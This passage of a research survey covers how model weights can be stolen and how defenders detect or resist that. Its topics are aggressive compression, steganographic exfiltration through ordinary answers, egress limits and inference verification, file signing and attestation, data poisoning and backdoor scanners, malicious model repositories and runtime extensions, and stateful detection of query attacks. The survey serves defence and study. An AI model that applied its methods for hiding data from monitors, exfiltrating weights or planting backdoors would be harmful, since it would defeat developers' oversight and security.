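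Companies already compress models two- to fourfold, but their versions have to run quickly. A thief can compress a model further because the copy can be repaired before use. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a learned codebook, then trained the rebuilt model further to repair it. They cut a model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which is about 14-fold compression, although they describe it as 16-fold. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The repair used roughly 0.01% as much text as the original training.

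There is less evidence for heavier compression. At 1.52 bits per weight, the score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test, although the model also got much less repair training. Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion weights. They based this on how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals, and did not fully test whether the model still worked.

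They also assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. Heavy compression partly avoids this loss of value because it keeps a rough version of every weight. Compressed to less than 4% of its original size, the smaller model still scored 48.4%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

A thief can also send the weights out through many servers at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, each server would send 100 megabytes, which takes 13 minutes at 1 megabit a second. No single server would look unusual, so defenders have to add up the traffic from all of them.

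### Limiting what can leave

A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, ranked defences by the attackers they could probably stop. Rinberg and colleagues summarise its five levels:

| Level | Attackers that the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
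| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most of those institutions' top-priority operations |

Egress limits are one way to reach the higher levels, because they can still work after an intruder has got in. A company could set them up as follows:

1. It keeps the weights inside a few secure environments and finds out what data legitimately leaves each one.
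2. It closes the other exits and caps the remaining traffic near the amount that customers need. Brown and colleagues credit this idea to Greenblatt (2024), who also suggested compressing the model's answers so that the cap could be lower.
3. It blocks any outgoing message that does not answer an incoming request.
4. It inspects the remaining messages to check that they have the expected format.
5. It raises an alarm when the traffic is unusual, and blocks it.

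When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as more experimental than the other new controls and gives no figures for them. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that it would be very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. Work on the limits had already taught its staff more about how data left its systems, which helped with detection in general. Anthropic also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

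These protections, known as ASL-3, are designed to guard against criminal groups, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights, but not against states that target Anthropic specifically. That puts the protections roughly at RAND's third level. Rinberg and colleagues wanted their work to help companies move from the third level to the fourth.

Any egress limit must leave enough bandwidth to serve customers. Brown and colleagues consider a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That traffic averages about 280 megabits a second, enough to carry away a terabyte of weights in eight hours, or a copy compressed 16-fold in half an hour. A thief who used the whole allowance would leave customers without answers, which somebody would soon notice, so a careful thief would use only a small share of it or hide the weights inside the answers.

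### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server uses random numbers to choose one. An intruder who controls the server can instead choose tokens that encode the stolen weights. If "large" and "big" are both likely, for example, "large" could stand for 0 and "big" for 1. An accomplice with a customer account then receives the answer and decodes it. This is steganography, hiding data in innocent-looking messages. A filter that looks for strings of numbers or improbable wording would miss it, because the text reads normally.

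Brown and colleagues estimate the length of such a theft in days as

*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes. They assume that the thief controls at most 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of all users, and can use at most a tenth of each answer. With those upper limits, the formula gives these times:

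| What each account receives per day | Whole model | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, one image and half an hour of speech | 6 days | 4½ hours |

Images and speech make such a difference because their files are much larger than text. A company can reduce the danger by generating them on separate servers, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only text.

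A theft that takes *T* days has a (1 − *p*)^*T* chance of finishing unnoticed, where *p* is the chance of detection on any one day. Brown and colleagues assume that *p* is 0.1%. The text-only theft would then succeed about 0.25% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. But they assume that *p* stays the same however many accounts the thief uses. If each account added its own risk of detection, using more accounts would shorten the theft but barely reduce the overall chance of being caught.

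### Checking answers against a trusted copy

Rinberg and colleagues propose detecting hidden data by running the model again. A server's random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. With the same model, question and seed, a server that isn't hiding data should produce the same tokens.

In this check, a gateway logs every question, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records. It then runs each question and answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position. This takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the model can process all the positions at once. Finally, the verification server scores each token by how plausible it is that an honest server chose it.

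The scores are necessary because even an uncompromised server can give different answers to the same question with the same seed. Computers round off their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question and seed to OpenAI's hosted 4o-mini 1,000 times, and the answers diverged at about 5% of the points they reached. For a small model on a local machine, the figure was 0.2%.

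A thief can therefore hide data only where the verification server would accept more than one token. A choice among *k* acceptable tokens carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a choice between two carries at most one bit. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the thief can send at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 16 if the server accepted any token. This limit holds no matter how the thief encodes the data.

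On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5% of the original capacity, which would slow a thief more than 200-fold. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

That estimate leaves out compression. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut the 200 days to less than two weeks. But the estimate also assumes that the thief receives every answer the service sends. If the thief received only 0.2% of the traffic, as in Brown and colleagues' example, even the compressed copy would take about 17 years to steal. Limiting how much any group of accounts can receive may therefore matter as much as the check itself.

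The check works only if the intruder has not also compromised the verification server or the logs, cannot predict which answers the server will sample, and cannot choose the seeds. It doesn't cover signals outside the text, such as small delays between tokens. The sample can be small. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 messages has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

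False alarms are a bigger problem. The paper's abstract gives a per-token false positive rate below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If errors are independent, a rate of 1% would mean at least one flagged token in 99% of harmless 500-token answers. A rate of 0.01% would still affect about 5% of them, or about 50,000 answers a day for a service that gives a million. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to each company to decide how to combine the scores.

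### Adding up weak evidence

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) initially tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token that was both implausible under the seed and outside the model's nine most likely choices. On four open-weight models, this rule raised an alarm within 250 answers on at least 98% of harmless streams. It also missed every theft by an intruder who did not know the seed, because that intruder used only tokens the model ranked highly.

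Their own method combines evidence from many answers. It first measures how often harmless answers contain a mismatch too large to be a near-tie. It then keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after each answer with such a mismatch and falls after each answer without one.

Suppose that 10% of harmless answers contain such a mismatch. The monitor could multiply the score by 5.5 after each answer with a mismatch and by 0.5 after each answer without one. On harmless traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If an intruder causes a mismatch in every answer, the score passes 200 after four answers.

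Ville's inequality guarantees that on harmless traffic such a score has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring the harmless rate, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. An ordinary detector with a fixed false positive rate keeps producing false alarms for as long as it runs.

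In every simulated stream, the method caught the intruder who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and it raised no false alarms. Someone who fully controls a server may well be able to get the seed. An intruder who knows it can hide data only in near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. On the model Qwen3-32B, the method always caught this intruder at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the intruder within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest mismatches were more frequent and often larger.

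A rate of 0.03 bits per token is very slow for stealing weights but fast enough for stealing a small secret. Sending out a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the average length in that test. Rinberg and colleagues note that a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup needs only the key.

The tests were also easier than real use. Each server handled one request at a time, so the tests lacked the variation that comes from a busy server, and the simulated streams reused the same 250 answers. The guarantee holds only while customers ask the same mix of questions as in the calibration period and the company leaves its software unchanged. The accomplice's decoder needed the probabilities of the leading tokens, which some companies' interfaces do not reveal. This helps the defender, though a slower code might work without those probabilities.

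### Making a stolen copy harder to use

CloakLM instead tries to make stolen memory useless. Many companies run their models in rented data centres, where someone else controls the hardware. An attacker there could read a GPU's memory from a neighbouring machine, or attach a device to the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Such a device leaves no trace in the system's logs, and the stolen data never passes through the company's egress monitor.

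Ordinary software stores a model's layers in order and in long unbroken stretches, so a thief can easily reassemble a raw copy. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them across the GPU's memory and fills the connection with dummy traffic. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the share of the model in unbroken stretches fell from over 90% to under 3%, and the time to copy 48 gigabytes rose from 45 seconds to over 8 minutes. The researchers could rebuild 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes of a protected one in that time. The protected model answered as quickly as the unprotected one, but took about a second longer per gigabyte to load.

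The simulated thief tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. A thief who could match pieces by their contents might do better, and Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder. They also assume that the host computer is secure, but an intruder who controls the inference server, as in the attacks through ordinary answers, can look up where each piece is. CloakLM also raises no alarm, so a company would not learn that someone had copied the memory.

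Brown and colleagues tested a similar defence against slow theft. The server regularly transforms the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. A standard matrix calculation undid much of the transformation, and one layer worked again after a few dozen training steps, but recovering a whole model was much harder. They had more success with hidden marks in the weights that record when and where the server held each copy. The marks survived further training, but the researchers did not test whether a thief could remove them deliberately. A mark can show where a theft took place only after the stolen model is found.

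### Thefts that bypass the monitor

An egress monitor cannot detect someone carrying a storage drive out of the building, or a copy made from a backup at another site unless it covers that site's traffic. A developer with valid credentials might upload a saved model to outside storage, and the monitor could record the transfer without any sign that it was unauthorised. Someone who copies a model through its answers removes no weights, so there is no weight transfer for the monitor to detect.

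An insider's request for access may be better evidence than their network traffic. Anthropic requires employees who need the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for access that expires after a limited time. This creates a record before any data moves, which defenders can compare with what the employee then does. These controls would not stop two employees who worked together, or one who had a good reason for access and then misused it. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

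## How can one tell that a model, its data or the software running it has been altered?

Some intruders want to change a model rather than copy it. A changed model may still answer normally almost every time, so a few test questions are unlikely to reveal the change. Defenders can start by checking the model's files, where they can detect any change.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. The fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its SHA-256 fingerprint.

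Suppose a company stores a model in 30 files and records each file's fingerprint when training ends. An intruder later edits a few weights in one file without changing its size or date. Before loading the model, the inference server computes the fingerprints again. That file's fingerprint no longer matches, so the server refuses to load the model and raises an alarm. The cause could also be a damaged disk or an unrecorded update, but the file has certainly changed. Reading a two-terabyte model at 5 gigabytes a second takes almost seven minutes, so a company is more likely to run this check when it loads the model than continuously. The check would miss any later change to the copy in memory.

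### Signatures and attestation

An intruder who can edit the weights may also be able to edit the list of fingerprints. A digital signature protects the list. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. For a model, the process has four steps:

1. The developer's software computes the fingerprint of every file in the model.
2. It signs the list of fingerprints and publishes the signature with the model.
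3. The user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected developer.
4. It computes the fingerprints of the downloaded files and compares them with the signed list.

The third step, checking who signed the model, matters because an impostor can sign one too. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a tool that requires the user to state whose signature they expect and which login service verifies that identity.

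Signing models is a recent practice. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that signs models of any format and size. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for the security of open-source software, then made the signature format a standard. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the tool, writes that Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting the standard too. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes signing models as a step towards tamper-proof records of how developers made them.

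Hardware attestation applies the same idea to the software on a machine. A security chip records the fingerprint of each program before it starts, from the first start-up code to the inference server. It combines them into one running value:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next program)

Removing or reordering a program changes the final value. To check the machine, an outside computer sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the final value, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an old, valid reply. If the final value differs from that of an approved machine, the outside computer can withhold the key that decrypts the weights.

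Attestation shows which programs started, but an intruder may take control of an approved program afterwards. It also covers only what the company chose to measure. Sharif proposes a longer chain of signed records that covers the training data, the weights, the running copy of the model and each answer. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. It includes separate signatures for quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits, because compressing a model changes its files and the original signature no longer applies.

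### Altered before anyone signed it

A successful signature check confirms that a model's files are the ones somebody signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes too far in describing it as confirmation that the model is exactly what its creators intended, because the signer may not know what the model learned. A signature also doesn't help if an intruder controls the signing process. In the second of the two LiteLLM attacks of 2026, in October, the intruder published the poisoned release through engineers' own accounts. A release system that signed everything it published would have signed the poisoned release too.

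Data poisoning lets an attacker change a model without editing its files. The attacker plants examples in the training data, perhaps by publishing web pages that the developer will collect, and the model learns from them when the developer trains it. This compromises the dataset even though nobody has broken into a machine. A fingerprint of the dataset will not reveal pages planted this way, because it only shows whether the data has changed since the developer collected it.

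Developers can search the data for examples that look unusual as a group, but this works only if there are enough of them. In tests on two standard sets of small images, the filters SPECTRE and TED detected at least 90% of poisoned images when these made up 2.5% of the data, but practically none at 0.5%. For an image classifier, this failure may be tolerable, because a simple poisoning attack hardly worked at 0.5%. Language models are more exposed. Sharif cites research from 2025 in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to work, regardless of the size of the model or dataset. In a collection of 100 million documents, that would be 0.00025%.

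### Searching for a backdoor

Poisoning often aims to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If *T* is the trigger, the model's answer *y* to an input *x* follows one probability distribution when *x* contains *T* and a different one otherwise:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *p*ᵦ(*y* | *x*) if not

Ordinary tests miss a model's backdoor unless a tester happens to type the trigger that activates it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers built backdoored models in 2024 and found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor.

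For image classifiers, researchers often reconstruct a trigger by searching for a small change that pushes many inputs into the same class. Language models have far more possible triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, so newer scanners look for other evidence. BAIT searches for the hidden output, since a poisoned model tends to give the rest of that output unusually high probability once it has the first token. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, because poisoned models adopt new backdoors more easily. To use ICLScan, the user must know what the hidden behaviour is.

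Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed Microsoft's scanner, which relies on a side effect of poisoning. Models memorise some of their training data, and the poisoned models in their tests memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A poisoned model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
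2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It cuts these into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, puts each in front of ordinary questions, and gives it a score.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers to other questions.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over several questions:

*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

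*A* measures how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the question. *H* is the uncertainty of the answer, and *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the importance of each. A real trigger should lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the question, gives a less uncertain answer, and is less likely to give its normal one.

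The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. It also found five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. On the fixed-sentence task, it did better than both rivals on every family of models that Bullwinkel and colleagues compared:

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
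|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The experiment shows that the method works on many models, but not whether it works on many different backdoors. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned all but two of them themselves. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish the very low false positive rate that a hub with a million models would need.

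The scanner can find candidates without advance knowledge of the backdoor, but its last step must detect a harmful change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that made a model give slightly worse medical advice would require a separate measure.

### When the scanners fail

Microsoft's scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. In the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed,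 the trigger either did not emerge from the recurring text or did not rank among the ten best candidates.

A backdoor may have a trigger other than a single fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings spread over a conversation, or that activate when someone trains the model further. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme, includes tests of a backdoor with two trigger phrases, one in the operator's standing instructions and one in the user's message. Neither phrase works alone, so a scanner that tries one candidate in one place might miss both.

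Triggers based on meaning are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that memorised examples can be too rare to find. However, the test used a single setting for choosing tokens and left out the scanner's later steps, so it does not show that the full scanner would fail.

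Qin, Hua and colleagues had an easier task because they already knew the hidden behaviour and only wanted to find what triggered it. They searched for changes to the model's internal numbers that produced the behaviour, then interpreted those changes. This method recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a suspect model to describe its own trigger.

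A defender can also try to detect when the backdoor activates instead of searching for its trigger. One way is to use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers while it runs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes detected imminent misbehaviour in deliberately poisoned models with an AUC above 99%, even without examples of the trigger. The paper cautions that the probes might not work on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

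Most of these methods need access to the model's internals, or at least to its token probabilities. ICLScan is an exception because it works from the model's answers to prompts. Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, so a customer who reaches a model only through an API cannot use it. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

### Malicious code in model files

Loading a model can also run a program. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can add commands to those instructions. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and descriptions of them. But a repository may contain scripts alongside the weights, and users often run those too.

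Hubs scan for such code. Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on uploaded files and lists the functions a pickle file would call, without loading the file. Microsoft scans prominent models in Foundry, its AI development platform, for malware. Like other signature detection, these scans can miss new or disguised code. In 2025 JFrog found three flaws in PickleScan, a popular scanner, that could let malicious files through.

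On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the repository imitated the name of a real OpenAI release, Privacy Filter, and copied its description almost word for word. The repository's loading script downloaded and ran a program that steals information from Windows computers. The repository was among the most popular on the platform until Hugging Face removed it. *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considered these figures almost certainly inflated, so the number of people who ran the script is unknown.

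A backdoor scan would have missed the malware, because it was not in the weights. Checking the files against fingerprints published on the fake page would not have helped either, since they would have matched. Checking that OpenAI had signed the files could have exposed the fake, but only if OpenAI had signed the real release. A host sensor on the victim's computer could have recorded Python downloading and starting a program.

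### (A)iSpy: a clean model on compromised software

A model without backdoors can still give answers chosen by an attacker if someone has altered the software that runs it. That software includes a runtime, which rearranges the model's calculations to suit a particular chip and then carries them out. Runtimes accept extensions from other developers because no single company can support every chip. These extensions work directly in the memory that holds the model's data, which makes them faster.

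In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built malicious extensions for two runtimes, ONNX Runtime and Nvidia's TensorRT. They assume the victim installs the extension as an ordinary package that promises to make models faster. The extension needs no administrator rights.

In the serving attack, the extension checks each input for a trigger, such as a small patch on a picture. If it finds one, it raises the score of the class the attacker wants; otherwise it passes on the model's answer. Suppose the model correctly gives a picture 9 points for "stop sign" and 4 for "speed limit". If the extension adds 6 to the second score, the system answers "speed limit". Rahaman and colleagues report that this worked every time in one test and 94% of the time in another. A version that needed no patch and targeted a whole category of pictures redirected at least 98.8% of them. The researchers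 tested the serving attack only on image classifiers.

Checks of the model miss this attack because the model is unchanged. Its fingerprint matches, its signature is valid, and its weights contain no backdoor for a scanner to find. Rahaman and colleagues also tested two methods that look for suspicious inputs by how the system responds to them. Both did little better than guessing, with AUCs between 50% and 62%.

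Most of the paper is about attacks during training, when the extension does change the weights. In one attack, the extension recognises a poisoned picture by a faint pattern and makes it count up to a thousand times as much as a normal one. On a standard set of small pictures, a single poisoned example then produced a backdoor that worked 97% of the time, compared with 0.3% on an unaltered runtime. In another attack, the extension hides the company's training settings in the weights, where an accomplice can read them after the model's release. In both cases, a signature added after training would cover the already altered weights, so checking it would not reveal the change.

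### Is it undetectable?

Rahaman and colleagues write in one appendix that the serving attack leaves a state that neither current model scanning nor black-box verification, which tests a system only through its inputs and outputs, can detect. In another appendix, however, they call the inspection of runtime files "a viable defense", and this second statement is better supported.

Five malware scanners, including ClamAV with 3.6 million signatures, did not flag the extension. But according to the paper, no public rules existed for this kind of program, so the test mainly shows that signature detection misses new malware. Another test used a classifier to recognise the attacks from simple statistics on the model's activity and timing. It was right 48% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. This is good evidence that those particular statistics don't reveal the attacks, but it doesn't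 rule out other kinds of host monitoring.

The extension avoids opening connections or starting programs because host sensors would detect that. Rules that look for unexpected shells would therefore miss it. But the runtime still has to load the extension from a file, so a host sensor can record which files a server loads, and defenders can compare them with an approved list. Rahaman and colleagues did not test this check. The serving attack also added about 2 to 5 milliseconds per input, which a company might notice if its classifier normally answers in a few milliseconds.

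Attestation would reveal an extension that an intruder added to an approved machine, if the measurement included extensions. It would not reveal a malicious package that the company had tested and approved, because the expected value would already include that package. The company also cannot easily attest to the rearranged calculations, because they vary with the chip, the settings and the runtime version, and there is no official version to compare them with.

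The company's most direct test is to run a sample of inputs through the same model on a trusted second system, which uses a different runtime without the suspect extension, and compare the answers. Harmless rounding differences should change a classifier's answer only when two classes are almost tied, but this attack can change the answer even when one class is clearly ahead.

The comparison would expose the attack sooner if the extension interfered more often. If it changed the answers for a category that made up 2.5% of inputs, 120 random comparisons would have a 95% chance of including at least one such input. If an attacker used a secret patch only five times and the company compared 1% of all inputs, the chance of checking at least one of those uses would be about 5%. Errors by the extension's trigger detector might make exposure more likely. In one set of tests, the detector wrongly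 reacted to between 1% and 3% of harmless inputs. At that rate in use, 300 comparisons would probably expose the extension, though Rahaman and colleagues also report a test in which accuracy on other inputs did not fall.

Comparing answers does not detect an extension that copies data without changing the output. One version copied 384 kilobytes of a language model's internal data to the computer's main memory per request, or about 39 megabytes a second at 100 requests a second. The attacker would still have to send the data out of the machine, and monitoring outbound traffic might reveal that.

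Rahaman and colleagues suggest restricting what each extension may read and change, repeating some calculations on an independent system, and measuring, from outside the runtime, energy use and data transfers. They have not built these defences. Repeating a sample of training steps would take much less computation than repeating the whole run, but any comparison with the original results would have to allow for rounding differences without hiding a small malicious change.

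| Asset | Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | Fingerprints in a signed list | Any change after signing | Poisoning before signing, and changes in memory |
| Training data | Fingerprints and outlier filters | Later edits, and large groups of poisoned examples | A few poisoned examples present from the start |
| Weights | Backdoor scan | Many fixed triggers with fixed outputs | Triggers based on meaning or made of several parts |
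| Model repository | Malware scan and publisher's signature | Known malicious code and impostors | New malware from a publisher the user trusts |
| Serving software | Approved-file list and attestation | Added or replaced extensions | A malicious extension that the company approved |
| Answers | Comparison with a trusted second system | Frequent changes to answers | Rare triggers, and spying that changes no answers |

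## Which sequences of queries betray someone preparing an attack on or with a model?

An outsider who cannot reach a model's files or software can still study the model by sending it queries. A single query is rarely suspicious. A provider has no reason for concern when a customer sends an image classifier a photo of a stop sign and gets the answer "stop sign". But a customer might want an adversarial example, which is a slightly altered picture that the classifier gets wrong. Without the model's weights, the customer can't calculate which alteration will work, so they usually change the picture a little, see how the answer changes, and try again, often thousands of times. Copying a model also takes many queries, because each answer reveals only a little about it.

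This kind of search produces long runs of nearly identical pictures, whereas honest customers mostly send pictures of different things. A provider that stores earlier queries can therefore notice the search before it succeeds.

### Measuring how close the queries are

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector on this idea in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. "Stateful" means that the detector keeps a history instead of judging each query alone. It works as follows:

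1. It saves each account's queries for a limited time.
2. A neural network turns every picture into a vector, here a list of 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar vectors.
3. When a new query arrives, the detector measures the distance from its vector to the 50 nearest earlier ones from the same account, and takes the average.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm, and the provider can close the account.

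The neural network is needed because comparing pixels directly is unreliable. Shifting a photo slightly to one side changes most of its pixels, although a person would hardly notice.

A small example uses vectors of two numbers, the three nearest neighbours and a threshold of 1. Two customers each send a picture with the vector (5, 5):

| | Earlier queries | Distances from (5, 5) | Average of the three smallest | Alarm |
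|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | (5, 2), (8, 9), (1, 2), (11, 13) | 3, 5, 5, 10 | 4.3 | No |
| Customer B | (5, 4.7), (5.3, 5.4), (4.4, 5.8), (11, 13) | 0.3, 0.5, 1, 10 | 0.6 | Yes |

The new picture is the same for both customers, so only their histories differ. Customer B's unrelated picture at (11, 13) makes no difference because the detector counts only the nearest neighbours.

Chen and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that 0.1% of the classifier's training pictures would trigger an alarm if sent in random order. They then ran two known attacks. The first needed an average of about 14,700 queries to find an adversarial example and set off an average of 288 alarms. The second needed about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks triggered about one alarm every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate because the detector needs 50 earlier queries to raise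 an alarm and clears its memory after each one.

Both attacks still succeeded every time. The detector only forces the attacker to open a new account after each alarm, so its value depends on how much accounts cost and whether the provider can link them. False alarms also close honest customers' accounts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an honest customer who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that real services might need a lower rate and that the method misses attacks prepared offline.

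### PRADA and Blacklight

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier detector, designed to catch people copying a model. For each new query, the detector records the distance to the closest earlier query that the model put in the same class. An honest customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. The copying programs of the time generated many of their queries artificially, so their distances clustered around a few values.

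Once a customer has sent 100 queries, PRADA calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic *W*, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the distances fit a bell curve more closely. It raises an alarm if *W* falls below a threshold. On a model that reads handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught all three attacks in the test, after 120, 130 and 5,560 queries, with no false alarms.

Attacks were harder to detect with traffic signs. A threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 caught all four, with false alarms in 0.1% of blocks of 50 harmless queries. However, that rate excludes harmless queries from a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Such queries set off many false alarms at the higher threshold, and Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA might not be reliable in every setting. *D-ADD* (2025) adds that PRADA is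 unsuitable for detecting several later methods of copying a model.

PRADA and the detector by Chen and colleagues examine one account at a time. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) designed *Blacklight* to compare each query with those of all customers. The older detectors were too slow for this. With a million small images stored, PRADA took 3.4 seconds to check a new one, and the detector by Chen and colleagues took 12 seconds.

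Blacklight uses fingerprints instead. It adds a secret value to the pixels and rounds them coarsely, so most tiny changes disappear. It then computes a hash of each short stretch of pixels and keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint. Similar pictures share many of these hashes. If more than 25 match those of an earlier picture, Blacklight rejects the new query. On small pictures this takes 4 to 8 milliseconds, even with a million fingerprints stored.

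Blacklight detected all eight attacks that Li and colleagues tested on four classifiers. It first detected seven of them after an average of two to eight queries, and the eighth after an average of 18 to 42. Because Blacklight rejected most of the attackers' queries, no attack found an adversarial example within 100,000 attempts, even if the attacker kept trying after each rejection.

Blacklight also flagged 0.37% of a million ordinary photos and 1.74% of frames from online videos. Before the video test, Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates, which made up almost 6% of the frames. A real camera would send such duplicates too. But a false alarm from Blacklight harms an honest customer less than one from a system that closes accounts, because the customer loses only one answer.

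### Adding the order of the answers

Later work showed that attackers can defeat similarity-based detectors, including Blacklight, by adapting to them. A provider can respond by lowering the similarity threshold at which queries count as suspicious, but this flags more honest customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) treats this trade-off as inherent to such detectors.

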